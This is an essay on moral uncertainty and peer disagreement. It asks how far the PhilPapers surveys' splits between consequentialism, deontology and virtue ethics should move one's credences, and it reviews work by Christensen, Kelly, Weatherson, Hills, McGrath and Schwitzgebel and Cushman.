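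This doesn't mean your credence should be 0.39. You may have an independent reason to trust your judgement more than theirs, and Christensen gives no formula for how far to move. But unlike the strong version, the weaker one doesn't require philosophers to be better than you at moral theory, as long as they aren't much worse.

In the literature on moral uncertainty, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make roughly this argument when they warn against overconfidence. Christensen reaches a similar conclusion about philosophy in general. He thinks that people on opposite sides of a philosophical dispute are fairly often peers, and that they shouldn't have "the sort of confidence that philosophers often seem to have". He points out that such disagreement is rare in much of mathematics and science but common where evidence is scarce or people are bad at responding to it, and he counts morality among those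 areas.

Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, disagrees. He knows that some people who reject his philosophical and political views are as well informed and as good at weighing arguments as he is, but he is inclined to think that he must have some insight that they lack and that he can't communicate. Christensen replies that the disagreement alone can't show which side has the insight. A deontologist could equally claim to have an insight that van Inwagen lacks.

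Christensen accepts that philosophy might make more progress if philosophers were overconfident, since people may explore and defend a theory more energetically when they are sure of it. That may be a good reason to want some philosophers to be certain of consequentialism, but it isn't evidence that consequentialism is true.

### Whether deference undermines itself

The equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Weatherson points out, and philosophers disagree about it. Lewis reports that only a minority of epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, hold views like his. So if you follow the experts on every philosophical question, it seems you should follow them on this one too and stop deferring to them.

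Lewis admits that this counts against his view, but he offers several replies. Philosophers who reject the equal-weight view may only mean that you are entitled to hold your ground, and they could still think you would be right more often if you didn't. The objection also shows at most that you shouldn't believe the view, which could still be true. And other theories have similar trouble when applied to themselves, including rules for acting under moral uncertainty, since you can be uncertain about those rules too. Lewis thinks it is much less plausible to ignore disagreement altogether, though that would be the easiest way to avoid the problem. If you believe that the bins go out on Thursday but see on Tuesday that all your neighbours have put theirs out, you should at least reconsider.

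He proposes being modest about everything except modesty itself, an exception he calls inelegant. It is also hard to justify. If we should follow epistemologists on other questions about rational belief, it is unclear why we should ignore them on how to respond to disagreement, a question many of them have studied closely.

Christensen makes no such exception. He writes that he should become less confident in his paper's conclusions if half of the peers who read it carefully remained unconvinced and he had no independent reason to think the mistake was theirs.

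The survey can still matter if you are less confident in the equal-weight view. Take again the consequentialist who starts at 0.8 and learns that philosophers are evenly split between her theory and deontology. She should move to about 0.5 if the equal-weight view is right and philosophers are her peers, and stay at 0.8 if disagreement is irrelevant. If her credence in the equal-weight view is only 0.4, and she weights the two answers accordingly, her new credence in consequentialism is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.68. This is below the 0.71 she needs to justify driving the stranger to the interview, so she should keep her promise. Averaging in this way is open to dispute, but if she does it, she should drive the stranger only if her credence in the equal-weight view is below about 0.29.

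## The case for judging the arguments instead of counting philosophers

Suppose Nora has spent ten years reading the arguments for consequentialism and deontology, and her credence in consequentialism is 0.8. Sam has read none of them and gives each theory 0.5. As before, the example leaves out virtue ethics. They both learn that among the ethics specialists who picked a single theory in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about half picked deontology and a third picked consequentialism. They agree that a lead like this is twice as likely if deontology is true as if consequentialism is true.

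Sam's credence in consequentialism should then fall from 0.5 to about 0.33. If Nora updates in the same way, her odds on consequentialism fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a credence of 0.67. That is below the 0.71 she needs to justify driving the stranger to the interview, so the survey would change what she does.

Nora could object in three ways. She could say that what she should believe depends on the arguments, which she has already read, and not on how many people they persuaded. She could say that it is bad to take moral views from other people, even reliable ones. Or she could say that nobody can tell whether the specialists are reliable. Each objection could succeed even if the others failed. Sam can't say he has read the arguments, but he could make either of the other two objections.

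### Counting the same reasons twice

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defends the right-reasons view. When two people have the same evidence and disagree, what each should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the arguments do favour consequentialism as strongly as Nora thinks, she can keep her credence at 0.8, and the deontologists who know the same arguments should change theirs. Just as a chess player can beat an equally good opponent, Nora can think she judged these arguments better than the deontologists did without thinking she is a better philosopher.

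Kelly adds a worry about double counting. A specialist who is asked why she accepts deontology will talk about promises and rights. She won't cite her own belief in it, because that belief is the result of weighing those reasons. Nora has weighed the same reasons, so if she then counts the specialist's belief as another reason, she seems to count them twice. Kelly compares this to car insurance. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers tend to drive recklessly, but an insurer that knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove would have no further use for his age.

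Sam hasn't read the arguments, so the specialists' opinions are his best evidence of how good those arguments are. He is like an insurer who knows only the driver's age. Kelly agrees that deferring makes sense in that position.

Kelly doesn't think the double-counting worry is decisive, and the insurance example suggests why. An insurer who can read only part of a driving record should still give some weight to the driver's age. Nora has read every argument, but she can misjudge how strong each one is. The specialists have tried to judge the same thing, so their answers are some evidence of whether she weighed the arguments well, though less than they are for Sam, who knows nothing about the arguments. Nora's odds start at 4 to 1. If the specialists' preference for deontology divides them by 1.25 instead of 2, her credence is 0.76 and she still drives the stranger. The survey changes her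 decision only if that factor is above 1.6, which would take her odds below 2.5 to 1, the equivalent of the threshold credence of 0.71.

There may also be evidence that Nora can't get from reading. In a later paper, Kelly discusses two people who watch a close horse race and disagree about who won. They saw the finish from different places, so each has evidence the other lacked, and once they share it they should both suspend judgement. Moral theories rest partly on people's reactions to cases, such as whether it seems wrong to kill one person to save five. If these reactions are like seeing a horse cross the line, each philosopher's answer gives Nora a little new evidence, and she isn't double counting when she uses it.

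Wedgwood (2010) would resist this. In *The moral evil demons*, he argues that what it is rational for you to believe depends on your own mental states, so your moral intuitions bear on your beliefs in a way that other people's beliefs don't. That may explain why Nora starts from her own reactions, but it is less clear why she should keep trusting them as much after learning that many careful people react differently.

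### How much the numbers count

Kelly moved partway towards the other side in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011). He imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture alone in her study. A colleague examines the proof carefully and declares it unsound, and everyone else she asks independently reaches the same verdict. The proof is correct, but Kelly thinks she can't reasonably remain almost certain of it. If their combined verdicts should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should have lowered it a little too.

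Kelly still rejects the equal-weight view. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You correctly arrive at 0.2, while your peer mistakenly arrives at 0.8. On the equal-weight view, you should both move to 0.5, regardless of who read the evidence correctly. The view also implies that if the evidence supports 0.3 and the two of you mistakenly arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, you become perfectly reasonable by comparing notes and settling on 0.8. Kelly doubts that comparing notes can make a bad judgement rational. On his "total evidence view", you have to take account of both the original evidence and what your peers made of it.

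This gives Kelly a reply to Elga, who argued that anyone who favours her own judgement in disagreements will end up certain that she is the better judge, which is absurd. Elga's argument works against a fixed rule such as "be 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree". Kelly recommends no such rule, since the evidence will support your view in some disagreements and your friend's in others. But Nora believes whatever she thinks the evidence supports, so in nearly every disagreement she will think it supports her view. Even if Kelly is right about what she ought to believe, his view may do little to help her work out what that is.

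Kelly also accepts that if enough peers judge the evidence independently, their opinions come to matter so much that the original evidence hardly counts. With hundreds of independent respondents split between theories, even Kelly would probably have Nora give up most of her confidence. On his view, she doesn't have to because philosophers don't reach their opinions independently, and "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

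His example comes from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted a distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. Cohen didn't think this was an accident. If a philosopher believes in rights because her teacher did, her answer adds no evidence to the teacher's, even if the teacher was an excellent judge. So before Nora lets the survey outweigh her own reading, she needs to know roughly how many independent judgements it contains.

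### Weatherson's externalism

In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) goes further than Kelly's later view. He asks how many pieces of evidence you have once you have made a judgement. You have the original evidence, and you also know that you, a fairly rational person, judged it a certain way. Using both seems like double counting, so one presumably makes the other redundant.

Weatherson explains this with the example of a detective. A suspect's fingerprints at the scene are evidence of guilt because they show that she was there. If the detective already knows that she was there during the crime, the fingerprints add nothing, so her presence "screens off" the fingerprints. Weatherson argues that the equal-weight view depends on judgements screening off evidence in this way. On that view, once Nora has formed her opinion, she has to set the arguments aside and treat her opinion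 as one among many.

He thinks this is backwards. Russell (2020), in a review also called *Normative Externalism*, mentions one absurd result, a team that wins more games than it plays. You could reach that result if you know that your forecasts of a baseball team's wins are usually too low, and you judge from its record that it will win 90 games. If that judgement replaces the record as your evidence, you should correct it to, say, 95. But 95 is now your judgement, and your judgements are usually too low, so you should correct it again, and so on until your forecast exceeds the number of games the team plays. If the record remains your evidence, you can correct for your bias once and stop.

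Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, argues that reasons screen off judgements. When people disagree, they should pool their reasons and believe whatever those reasons support, instead of averaging their conclusions. The two methods often lead to the same belief, but they give surveys very different weight. The PhilPapers surveys collected conclusions and almost no reasons, so on Weatherson's view they give Nora very little to pool. She could still use them to find gaps in her reading. If she has never taken virtue ethics seriously and learns that a quarter of respondents in 2020 chose only that theory, she has a good reason to read about it.

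Judging the arguments yourself is harder to defend when you have evidence that your own reasoning has gone wrong. Weatherson discusses Milica, whose reliable friend Danail tells her that he saw someone they know at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at assessing testimony. Weatherson thinks she should stay as confident as before, because the drug is no evidence that Danail is unreliable or that he saw nobody. Russell replies that even if Milica starts from good evidence, she can't trust her conclusion. Russell seems right. Disagreement among philosophers is the same sort of evidence of error as the drug, though much weaker, so Nora shouldn't ignore it completely.

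Weatherson's externalism also covers action. He thinks the standards that matter most are the true ones, even if you don't accept them and couldn't reasonably have been expected to. In one of his cases, a woman doesn't know whether a late abortion is morally like killing a three-year-old. She can help her friend get one, report her friend, or play safe by doing nothing. Weatherson thinks she should help if abortion is permissible and report her friend if it is murder, so he denies that she should play safe. If he is right, Nora's credence, wherever she got it, has no bearing on whether she should drive the stranger. But whether he is right about action doesn't settle whether Nora should base her credence on the arguments or copy it from the survey.

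### Moral understanding

Suppose a friend with excellent judgement tells you that it would be wrong to read your teenage daughter's messages, and you believe her. You may now know this, but you can't explain why it's wrong or work out whether it would also be wrong to track your daughter's phone.

Alison Hills, whose *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) is a central paper on this subject, would say that you lack moral understanding. On her account, this means being able to give moral explanations, follow other people's, and draw moral conclusions for yourself. A friend can't give you these abilities just by telling you that something is wrong. Hills thinks a virtuous person is an authority on what is right, and *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her description of such a person as "her own moral compass", whereas somebody who relies on a trustworthy friend merely has access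 to one.

Enoch tries to explain a related worry about motives. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and the philosopher Sarah McGrath have both argued that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action, such as leaving the messages alone out of respect for your daughter's privacy. This objection doesn't depend on your friend's reliability, so it would still apply if philosophers were right 99% of the time.

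The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives you knowledge at best and that understanding is better, but points out that it doesn't follow that testimony is bad or that you would understand more if you ignored it. That seems right about Sam. Hills gives him a good reason to spend a free month reading moral philosophy, but if he has to decide this morning, ignoring the specialists won't make him understand anything. Enoch's point about risk also applies, since the people Sam might wrong have more at stake than the quality of his understanding.

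In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also argues that understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Somebody who has lost a parent may understand what a grieving friend needs better than somebody who can explain it fluently. On either account, Nora's ten years don't guarantee that she understands why consequentialism is true, because nobody can understand why something is true if it is false.

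Most of this concerns believing outright that something is wrong because somebody told you so. If Sam instead takes a credence of 0.33 in consequentialism from the survey and uses it to choose under uncertainty, he doesn't believe consequentialism or deontology on anybody's word. He can still understand why the stranger's interview matters and why his promise gives his friend a claim on him. The survey only affects how much weight he gives each consideration, and that weight is the only thing he can't explain. So Hills's objection is much weaker against using survey-based credences than against becoming a deontologist because of the results.

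Part of the worry about motives remains. If Sam keeps his promise because a weighted sum favored it, he may seem to care more about doing whatever is right than about his friend. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, makes this complaint about anyone who tries to avoid moral risk, and calls the motive "moral fetishism", a term from Michael Smith. Sepielli (2016) replies that you can take account of moral uncertainty without having this motive, and that how good your motives are doesn't settle what you should do. The promise case supports Sepielli, because Sam can give his friend's claim more weight after seeing the survey and then keep his promise for his friend's sake.

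### Identifying moral experts

On Kelly's account, if you know from long experience that it rains on 80% of the days when a forecaster predicts rain, you can treat her prediction as evidence of rain, just as you would treat a litmus test as evidence of acid. Nobody can compile such a track record for moral philosophers. To count how often they had been right, you would need the correct answers to moral questions, which you could get only from your own moral views or somebody else's.

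In papers published in 2008 and 2011, McGrath argues from this that your beliefs about controversial moral questions aren't knowledge. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, her argument assumes the equal-weight view. It also assumes that you should treat any other person as a peer on moral matters, because you have no independent way to pick out the better judges.

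This is a serious problem for treating the surveys as evidence. In the earlier example, a small difference in philosophers' accuracy decided whether the foundation head's money went to the hens. If McGrath is right, nobody could measure their accuracy that precisely.

But McGrath's argument doesn't help Nora defend her 0.8. If she can't show that the specialists are good judges, she can't show that she is one either. The argument undermines the special authority of philosophers, but it leads to more deference, because if everybody is Nora's peer on moral matters, she should give weight to the opinions of bus drivers and accountants as well as philosophers. It also relies on the equal-weight view, which Kelly and Weatherson reject, so she can't comfortably combine it with their arguments.

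King (2011) argues in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that McGrath's key premise is poorly supported and probably false. In response, McGrath conceded that people may once have been able to tell who was more likely to be wrong, but maintained that they can't now. Sherman replies in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that they still can. He thinks supporters of marriage equality and gender equality are in a position to regard their opponents as more likely to be mistaken.

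You can also check, without knowing the correct answer to a moral question, whether somebody has her facts right, contradicts herself, stands to gain from her conclusion or has heard the main objections. Researchers can test whether philosophers' answers change with things that everyone agrees are irrelevant. These checks let you dismiss some people and trust others a little more, though they don't give you a success rate. They are less useful for choosing between moral theories, because each side has well-informed and consistent philosophers.

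### Why deference seems odd if there are moral facts

McGrath thinks our unease about moral experts also causes trouble for moral realism, though she doesn't claim to solve the puzzle definitively (*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, 2011). If there are moral facts and some are hard to discover, you would expect some people to be better than others at discovering them, as in chemistry. Deferring to those people should then seem as normal as believing a chemist. But most people would find it strange if someone said their only reason for thinking lying is wrong was that an expert had told them so. An anti-realist can explain this by saying that there are no moral facts for an expert to know.

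*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation, that moral deference seems suspicious because it usually means deferring to somebody no better placed than you are. It would be just as odd to replace your answer to a sum with that of a friend who is equally good at arithmetic. The lack of an independent check on moral expertise would also explain the unease, since even if some people are moral experts, it is strange to defer to someone when you can't tell whether she is one. A realist can accept either explanation.

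Another possibility is that moral truths are easier to see than other truths, so people rarely need experts. *Ethics How Hard Can It Be* (2025) points out that a realist would then have to explain why they are easier to see, since anti-realists are usually the ones who try to narrow the gap between what we think and what is the case. Some simple moral truths may be this easy to see, such as that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, but the choice between consequentialism and deontology isn't, since people who spend their careers on it still disagree.

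### What a credence means to an anti-realist

About a third of the philosophers who took a side in the 2009 survey were moral anti-realists. A realist's credence in consequentialism is how likely she thinks it is to be true. An anti-realist's credence could be something else, depending on which kind of anti-realism she holds.

An error theorist thinks moral claims are meant to state facts but there are no such facts, so consequentialism and deontology are both false. Her credence in each is close to 0, and learning how philosophers divide between them won't raise it. She may see their disagreement as support for her view. As Kelly notes, philosophers often argue that fundamental ethical disagreement persists because there are no moral facts to agree on. A realist who found that argument convincing would have to lower her credence in every moral theory.

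Expressivists think that when you call something wrong, you express an attitude such as disapproval instead of describing a fact. This view makes it harder to say what a credence would be. It can't just be the strength of the attitude, because you can be completely sure that a white lie is slightly wrong and quite unsure whether abortion is gravely wrong. An expressivist could instead treat Nora's 0.8 as her confidence that she would still accept consequentialism if she knew more and thought about it longer.

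That is a prediction about Nora, and a survey could help her make it only if the people surveyed started out with attitudes like hers. She would learn little from the overall split, and more from people who had already accepted consequentialism and then kept thinking about it. The closest group in the PhilPapers surveys is the people who answered in both 2009 and 2020. Consequentialism lost support among them, but the totals don't show how many of the original consequentialists changed their minds.

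## What choosing a moral theory in the survey means

If 24% of philosophers choose consequentialism in a survey, we can conclude that 24% believe it and the rest believe something incompatible with it only if the options exclude one another and people choose what they believe. For the shares to serve as a full set of credences, the options must also cover every possible view. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, accept a common complaint that the answers in the 2020 survey were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. They had meant people to use the "alternative" and "combination" answers in such cases, but concede that not everybody noticed them.

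### Whether virtue ethics competes with the other two

Consequentialism and deontology are theories of what makes an act right. People often introduce virtue ethics as an answer to a different question, what sort of person to be, but consequentialists and deontologists can answer that question too. A consequentialist can say that honesty is a virtue because honest people do more good over a lifetime, and a deontologist can say that a good person reliably respects other people's rights. So a philosopher who thinks ethics should pay more attention to character could choose virtue ethics in the survey without rejecting either of the other theories.

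If that is what respondents meant, the people who chose only virtue ethics took no side between the other two theories, and a comparison of those two should leave them out. In 2009, 241 people chose deontology and 220 chose consequentialism, a split of 52% to 48% in favour of deontology. The 2020 exclusive shares give 52% to 48% in favour of consequentialism. Your credence in virtue ethics would be a separate matter, since you could be almost certain of virtue ethics whichever of the other two you favoured.

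Virtue ethicists can reply that they have their own account of right action, on which an act is right if a person of good character would do it in the circumstances. This account competes with the other theories at least over why acts are right, even if they could agree about which acts are right. A deontologist thinks a good person keeps her promise because the promise binds her, while on the virtue account keeping the promise is right because a loyal and kind person would keep it. The virtue account would be circular if a good person were just someone who does what is right, so virtue ethicists need another way to identify the virtues. One suggestion is that they are the traits people need in order to live well.

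The 2020 answers suggest that most respondents treated virtue ethics as a rival to consequentialism and deontology. Deontology's supporters were the most likely to combine their theory with another. If respondents had thought virtue ethics answered a separate question, you would expect its supporters to do that most often. Supporters of virtue ethics also tended to reject moral generalism, roughly the view that general principles settle what is right from case to case (the correlation was −0.40, which is strong for this survey). Many of them therefore seem to disagree with both consequentialists and deontologists, because they doubt that there are principles of the kind most in those groups are looking for.

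### Theories with no option of their own

Oxford University Press' *Part 2 Summary*, which accompanies a collection of readings in ethics, describes several theories that the survey didn't list. Natural law theorists think that morality consists in fulfilling our human nature. The summary also describes feminist ethics and the theory of prima facie duties, according to which there are several independent, fundamental moral rules, none of them absolute. The survey didn't list contractualism either. On one version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

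Someone who believes in prima facie duties could have answered the 2020 question in at least three ways. She thinks you sometimes have to keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good, so she could have chosen deontology. She also thinks you have a duty to help people, so she could have accepted both deontology and consequentialism. Or she could have chosen "alternative view" and written in pluralism. Adding up these answers would not show how many people share her view, because most of the people who chose deontology or a combination hold some other view.

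This affects what you can do with a credence in deontology. In the example of the promise and the stranded stranger, the threshold of 0.71 came from a margin of 4 units for driving her on consequentialism and 10 for the promise on deontology. But suppose half of your credence in deontology belongs to a milder version that also favours the promise, but by only 2 units. The average margin is then 6 units, and you should drive the stranger if

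4*c* > 6(1 − *c*), which means *c* > 0.6.

Somebody with a credence of 0.65 in consequentialism would keep her promise under the original figures and break it under the new ones. She can't learn from the survey which figures to use, because strict and mild deontologists gave the same answer.

### Restating one theory as another

Suppose a deontologist thinks that you mustn't break a promise even to stop two strangers from breaking theirs. A consequentialist who counts every broken promise as equally bad would tell you to break yours, since one broken promise is better than two. But another consequentialist could say that the outcome in which you break a promise is worse *for you to bring about* than the one in which two strangers break theirs. If the goodness of an outcome can depend in this way on who is acting, then bringing about the best outcome requires you to keep your promise, just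 as the deontologist's rule does.

Philosophers call this kind of restatement consequentializing, and its defenders think it works for most deontological theories. Critics object that it leaves very little of consequentialism. The restated theory gives up the idea that an outcome is equally good or bad whoever brings it about, which was part of consequentialism's appeal. Whether the restated theory still counts as consequentialism is mostly a question about how to use the word, and the PhilPapers survey gave respondents no definition.

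Two philosophers who agree about every act could therefore have chosen different options. If 11 of the 241 people who chose deontology in 2009 had described the same view in consequentialist terms, consequentialism would have come first by 231 to 230. Somebody who followed philosophers' favourite theory would then have switched to consequentialism, although no philosopher had changed her mind about what anybody should do. To avoid this, you would have to group theories by what they recommend and how strongly, which the survey doesn't do.

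A more ambitious claim is that the best versions of the theories agree. A deontologist might look for the principles that everybody could rationally accept, and a consequentialist for the principles that would make things go best if everybody accepted them. If the consequentialist's principles are also the only ones that everybody could rationally accept, both will end up with the same list. They would still disagree about why acts are right, but you wouldn't need to settle that before deciding what to do.

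That would make the three-way split matter much less in practice. But the claim is only about the best versions, and a philosopher who chose "consequentialism" may hold a different one. You would also need some idea of which versions are best before you could act on them. You can look at what the same philosophers said about particular cases to see how far the versions they actually hold agree.

### Labels and verdicts

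Both surveys asked about the trolley case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* quotes Judith Thomson's 1976 version, in which Edward is driving a trolley when its brakes fail. He can save five people on the track ahead only by turning onto a side track, where he will kill one person. The 2020 survey added the footbridge case, in which you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge. Both questions asked what one ought to do.

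| Percentage answering | Switch or push | Don't | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, 2009, 99 departments | 68.2 | 7.6 | 24.2 |
| Trolley, 2020, comparable departments | 66.2 | 11.9 | 21.9 |
| Trolley, 2020, all respondents | 63.4 | 13.3 | 23.4 |
| Footbridge, 2020, all respondents | 22.0 | 56.0 | 22.0 |

Switching in the trolley problem is far more popular than any moral theory. Only 31% of respondents endorsed consequentialism in 2020, so many who would switch must favour another theory. A deontologist can support switching by arguing that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does and should kill one person rather than five. However, the survey's wording doesn't make clear whether the respondent is the driver or a bystander. A bystander who does nothing only lets five people die, which many deontologists consider less bad than killing one.

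Somebody's answer to the trolley question is weak evidence of which moral theory they hold. The trolley answers correlate most strongly with the footbridge answers, at 0.33. Their next strongest correlation with any other main question is 0.28, so no moral theory correlates with them more strongly than that. Of the 377 people in the footbridge correlation who would push the man, 370 would also switch.

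The footbridge case divides the theories more sharply. In PhilPapers' results, saying "push" correlates more strongly with choosing consequentialism (0.42) than with any answer to the other main questions. Of the 482 consequentialists included in this figure, 230 (48%) would push the man, compared with 115 (14%) of the 845 people who didn't favour consequentialism. So the versions of the theories that respondents hold don't all lead to the same verdicts, though the best versions might.

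Still, slightly more than half of these consequentialists (252) either said not to push or were undecided, although pushing saves four more lives. Some of them also endorsed another theory, but only 159 consequentialists in the whole survey did, so at least 93 endorsed consequentialism alone and still didn't say "push". Some may think that people will do more good in the long run if they firmly refuse to kill. Others may only lean towards consequentialism and trust their reaction to the case more than the theory.

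You therefore can't work out what philosophers would do by assuming that everyone who chose a theory accepts its textbook verdict. It is better to ask them about the particular case, but even then the options can be too narrow. In 2020, 63 people gave an alternative answer to the trolley question, and "permissible" was one of the most common words in their replies. The question was about what one ought to do, so it had no option for somebody who thinks you may switch but don't have to. On the footbridge question, nine of the 55 alternative answers mentioned jumping, presumably because the respondents thought you should sacrifice yourself instead.

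Some evidence suggests that changes in the labels reflect changes in moral opinion. Among the people who answered both surveys, support for switching fell from 74.8% to 67.4%, and in the same period support for consequentialism fell by about six percentage points. These totals don't show whether the same individuals changed both answers, but both shifts are in the direction you would expect if some people had become less consequentialist.

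### Whether an answer reports a belief

Most people who picked a theory in 2009 only leaned towards it. In some of its comparisons, PhilPapers scores an answer at 100 if the respondent accepts a view, 75 if she leans towards it, 50 if she is neutral, 25 if she leans towards another option and 0 if she rejects it. These scores can't be credences, because credences in three rival theories can't add up to more than 100%. Somebody who leans towards deontology gets 75 for deontology and 25 for each of the other two theories, a total of 125, and somebody who is undecided gets 50 for each, a total of 150.

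Even somebody who accepts a theory may not believe it in the ordinary sense. Imagine a philosopher who accepts deontology but knows that consequentialism is about as popular among colleagues who have read the same arguments. If the equal-weight view is right, and she should give their judgments as much weight as her own, her credence in deontology should be about a half at most, which is too low for belief. Yet she still seems sincere when she calls herself a deontologist.

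One explanation is that philosophers state their views without taking other people's opinions into account. Suppose a teacher asks five children to work out a sum separately and write down what they get. One child gets 62 and then notices that the other four all wrote 64. If she follows the instructions, she will still write 62, although she would now bet on 64. A philosopher's "I accept deontology" may be like the child's 62, a report of what the arguments seem to her to support.

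If respondents answered like this, their answers aren't their credences but are more useful as evidence. The teacher learns more from five separate answers than from one answer and four copies. Lewis's example of Adam and Beatrice illustrates the same point.

Philosophers may also defend a theory because it is worth working on. Suppose everybody in a scientific field has a credence of 0.8 in one hypothesis and 0.2 in its rival. It might still make sense for three of the field's ten laboratories to work on the rival, because it could turn out to be right and the other seven are already working on the first hypothesis. If you estimated credences by counting laboratories, you would give the rival 0.3, although everybody's credence in it is 0.2. Similarly, a philosopher could endorse consequentialism by building on it and answering objections to it, without thinking that it is probably true.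 The split in survey answers would then partly reflect how philosophers have divided up the work.

This is less likely to be true of most respondents, because they don't work on moral theory and have no research in it to defend. It is a bigger worry for specialists in ethics, who may have spent years developing one theory, but theirs are also the answers you might want to count for more.

Other answers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey suggest that philosophers generally think they have beliefs about philosophy. 56% said that there is a lot of philosophical knowledge and only 4% that there is none, and on most accounts, knowing something requires believing it. About 70% also said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, so they may see no reason to give up a belief just because their colleagues reject it. But respondents may have been thinking of less disputed questions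 than the choice of a moral theory. The survey didn't measure confidence, so its results don't show how many respondents believe the theory they chose.

### Different credences from the same answers

This makes it harder to turn the answers into credences. Dropping the "other" group in 2009 and rescaling the rest would be reasonable if one of the three theories had to be right and the people in that group hadn't decided which. Keeping the group leaves 32% assigned to none of the three, but this would not mean a credence of 0.32 in some unlisted theory, because many of those people were undecided or accepted more than one option.

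A better method is to drop only the roughly 14% of respondents who were undecided, didn't know the issue well enough or gave one of the rarer answers. The remaining "other" answers then come to 22%, with about 14 points from combined or intermediate views and about 7 from people who rejected all three theories or preferred an alternative. You could also use the 2020 exclusive shares.

| Percentage for | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics | No single listed theory |
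|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, dropping all "other" answers | 38 | 35 | 27 | 0 |
| 2009, keeping all "other" answers | 26 | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| 2009, dropping mainly the undecided | 30 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| 2020, exclusive shares | 20 | 21 | 25 | 34 |

A philanthropist who divides $10 million in proportion to her credences would give $3.8 million to causes that deontologists favour if she took her credences from the first row, and $2 million if she took them from the last. If she used the third row, about $700,000 would go to theories outside the list, and she could not tell from the 2009 percentages which theories those are.

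## Whether philosophers judge moral questions better than others

Any method of turning survey answers into credences is worth using only if philosophers are reasonably good at judging moral questions. In *Moral experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that they should be. He gave the example of someone wondering whether it is wrong to eat meat. She has to gather information, pick out what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and watch for bias from her own wish to eat meat. Singer concluded that people who know the concepts and arguments, and have plenty of time, should reach well-founded answers more often than people who don't.

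*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, reports that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they disagree about what it consists in. Philosophers have an interest in believing that their training has this benefit.

In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) disagrees with Singer. He argues that modern moral philosophers treat even a fully developed theory as anchored in common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. He doesn't think the usual objections, that philosophers disagree so much and that nobody has a clear way to identify the experts, count against their expertise. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, replies that the argument from common-sense morality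 fails.

Even if Archard is right about where moral theories start, philosophers could still be better at building them. Native English speakers know which sentences sound wrong, and linguists rely on them for this, but most can't state the rules of grammar. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise in building theories, since only they can fully develop a set of moral judgements. That is roughly the expertise you would want for choosing between consequentialism and deontology. His argument counts more against the idea that philosophers react better to particular cases, which is what most of the experiments test.

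### Whether the order of cases sways philosophers

Researchers have no agreed list of correct answers to moral questions, so they have mostly changed something that shouldn't matter and checked whether people's verdicts change. If philosophical training helps people eliminate bias, as Singer expected, philosophers' verdicts should change less than other people's.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged several pairs of cases in varying order, including switching the trolley and pushing the man off the footbridge. People who saw pushing first tended to call it bad and then call switching about equally bad, while those who saw switching first tended to accept it and then condemn pushing. Among philosophers, 54% rated the two acts the same when switching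 came first, and 73% did when pushing came first. The figures for other academics were 55% and 71%. The 91 philosophers who had a PhD and specialised or claimed competence in ethics were no less affected by the order, at 50% and 75%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm somebody as a means to a good result than as a side effect of bringing it about. This doctrine would explain why you may switch but not push. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen switching first, compared with 46% if they had seen pushing first. When the order of a second pair of cases favored the same answer, the gap widened, to 70% versus 28%. Among the ethics PhDs, it was 62% versus 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that philosophers'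 skill lies partly in finding principles to justify reactions they share with everybody else.

This would weaken the surveys as evidence, because the doctrine is a general principle that philosophers have debated for decades. But the result didn't replicate in a second, larger study. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time 59% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing switching first and 62% after seeing it second. The margin of error rules out an effect as large as the original 16 points, at least for the whole group. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the new questionnaire had different cases around the trolley problem and told half the participants to reflect, which may have affected the result.

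Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' verdicts on them about as much as other academics' verdicts. Participants in the reflection group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and the researchers encouraged them to think about other versions of each case. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, but the order affected their verdicts just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem well, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

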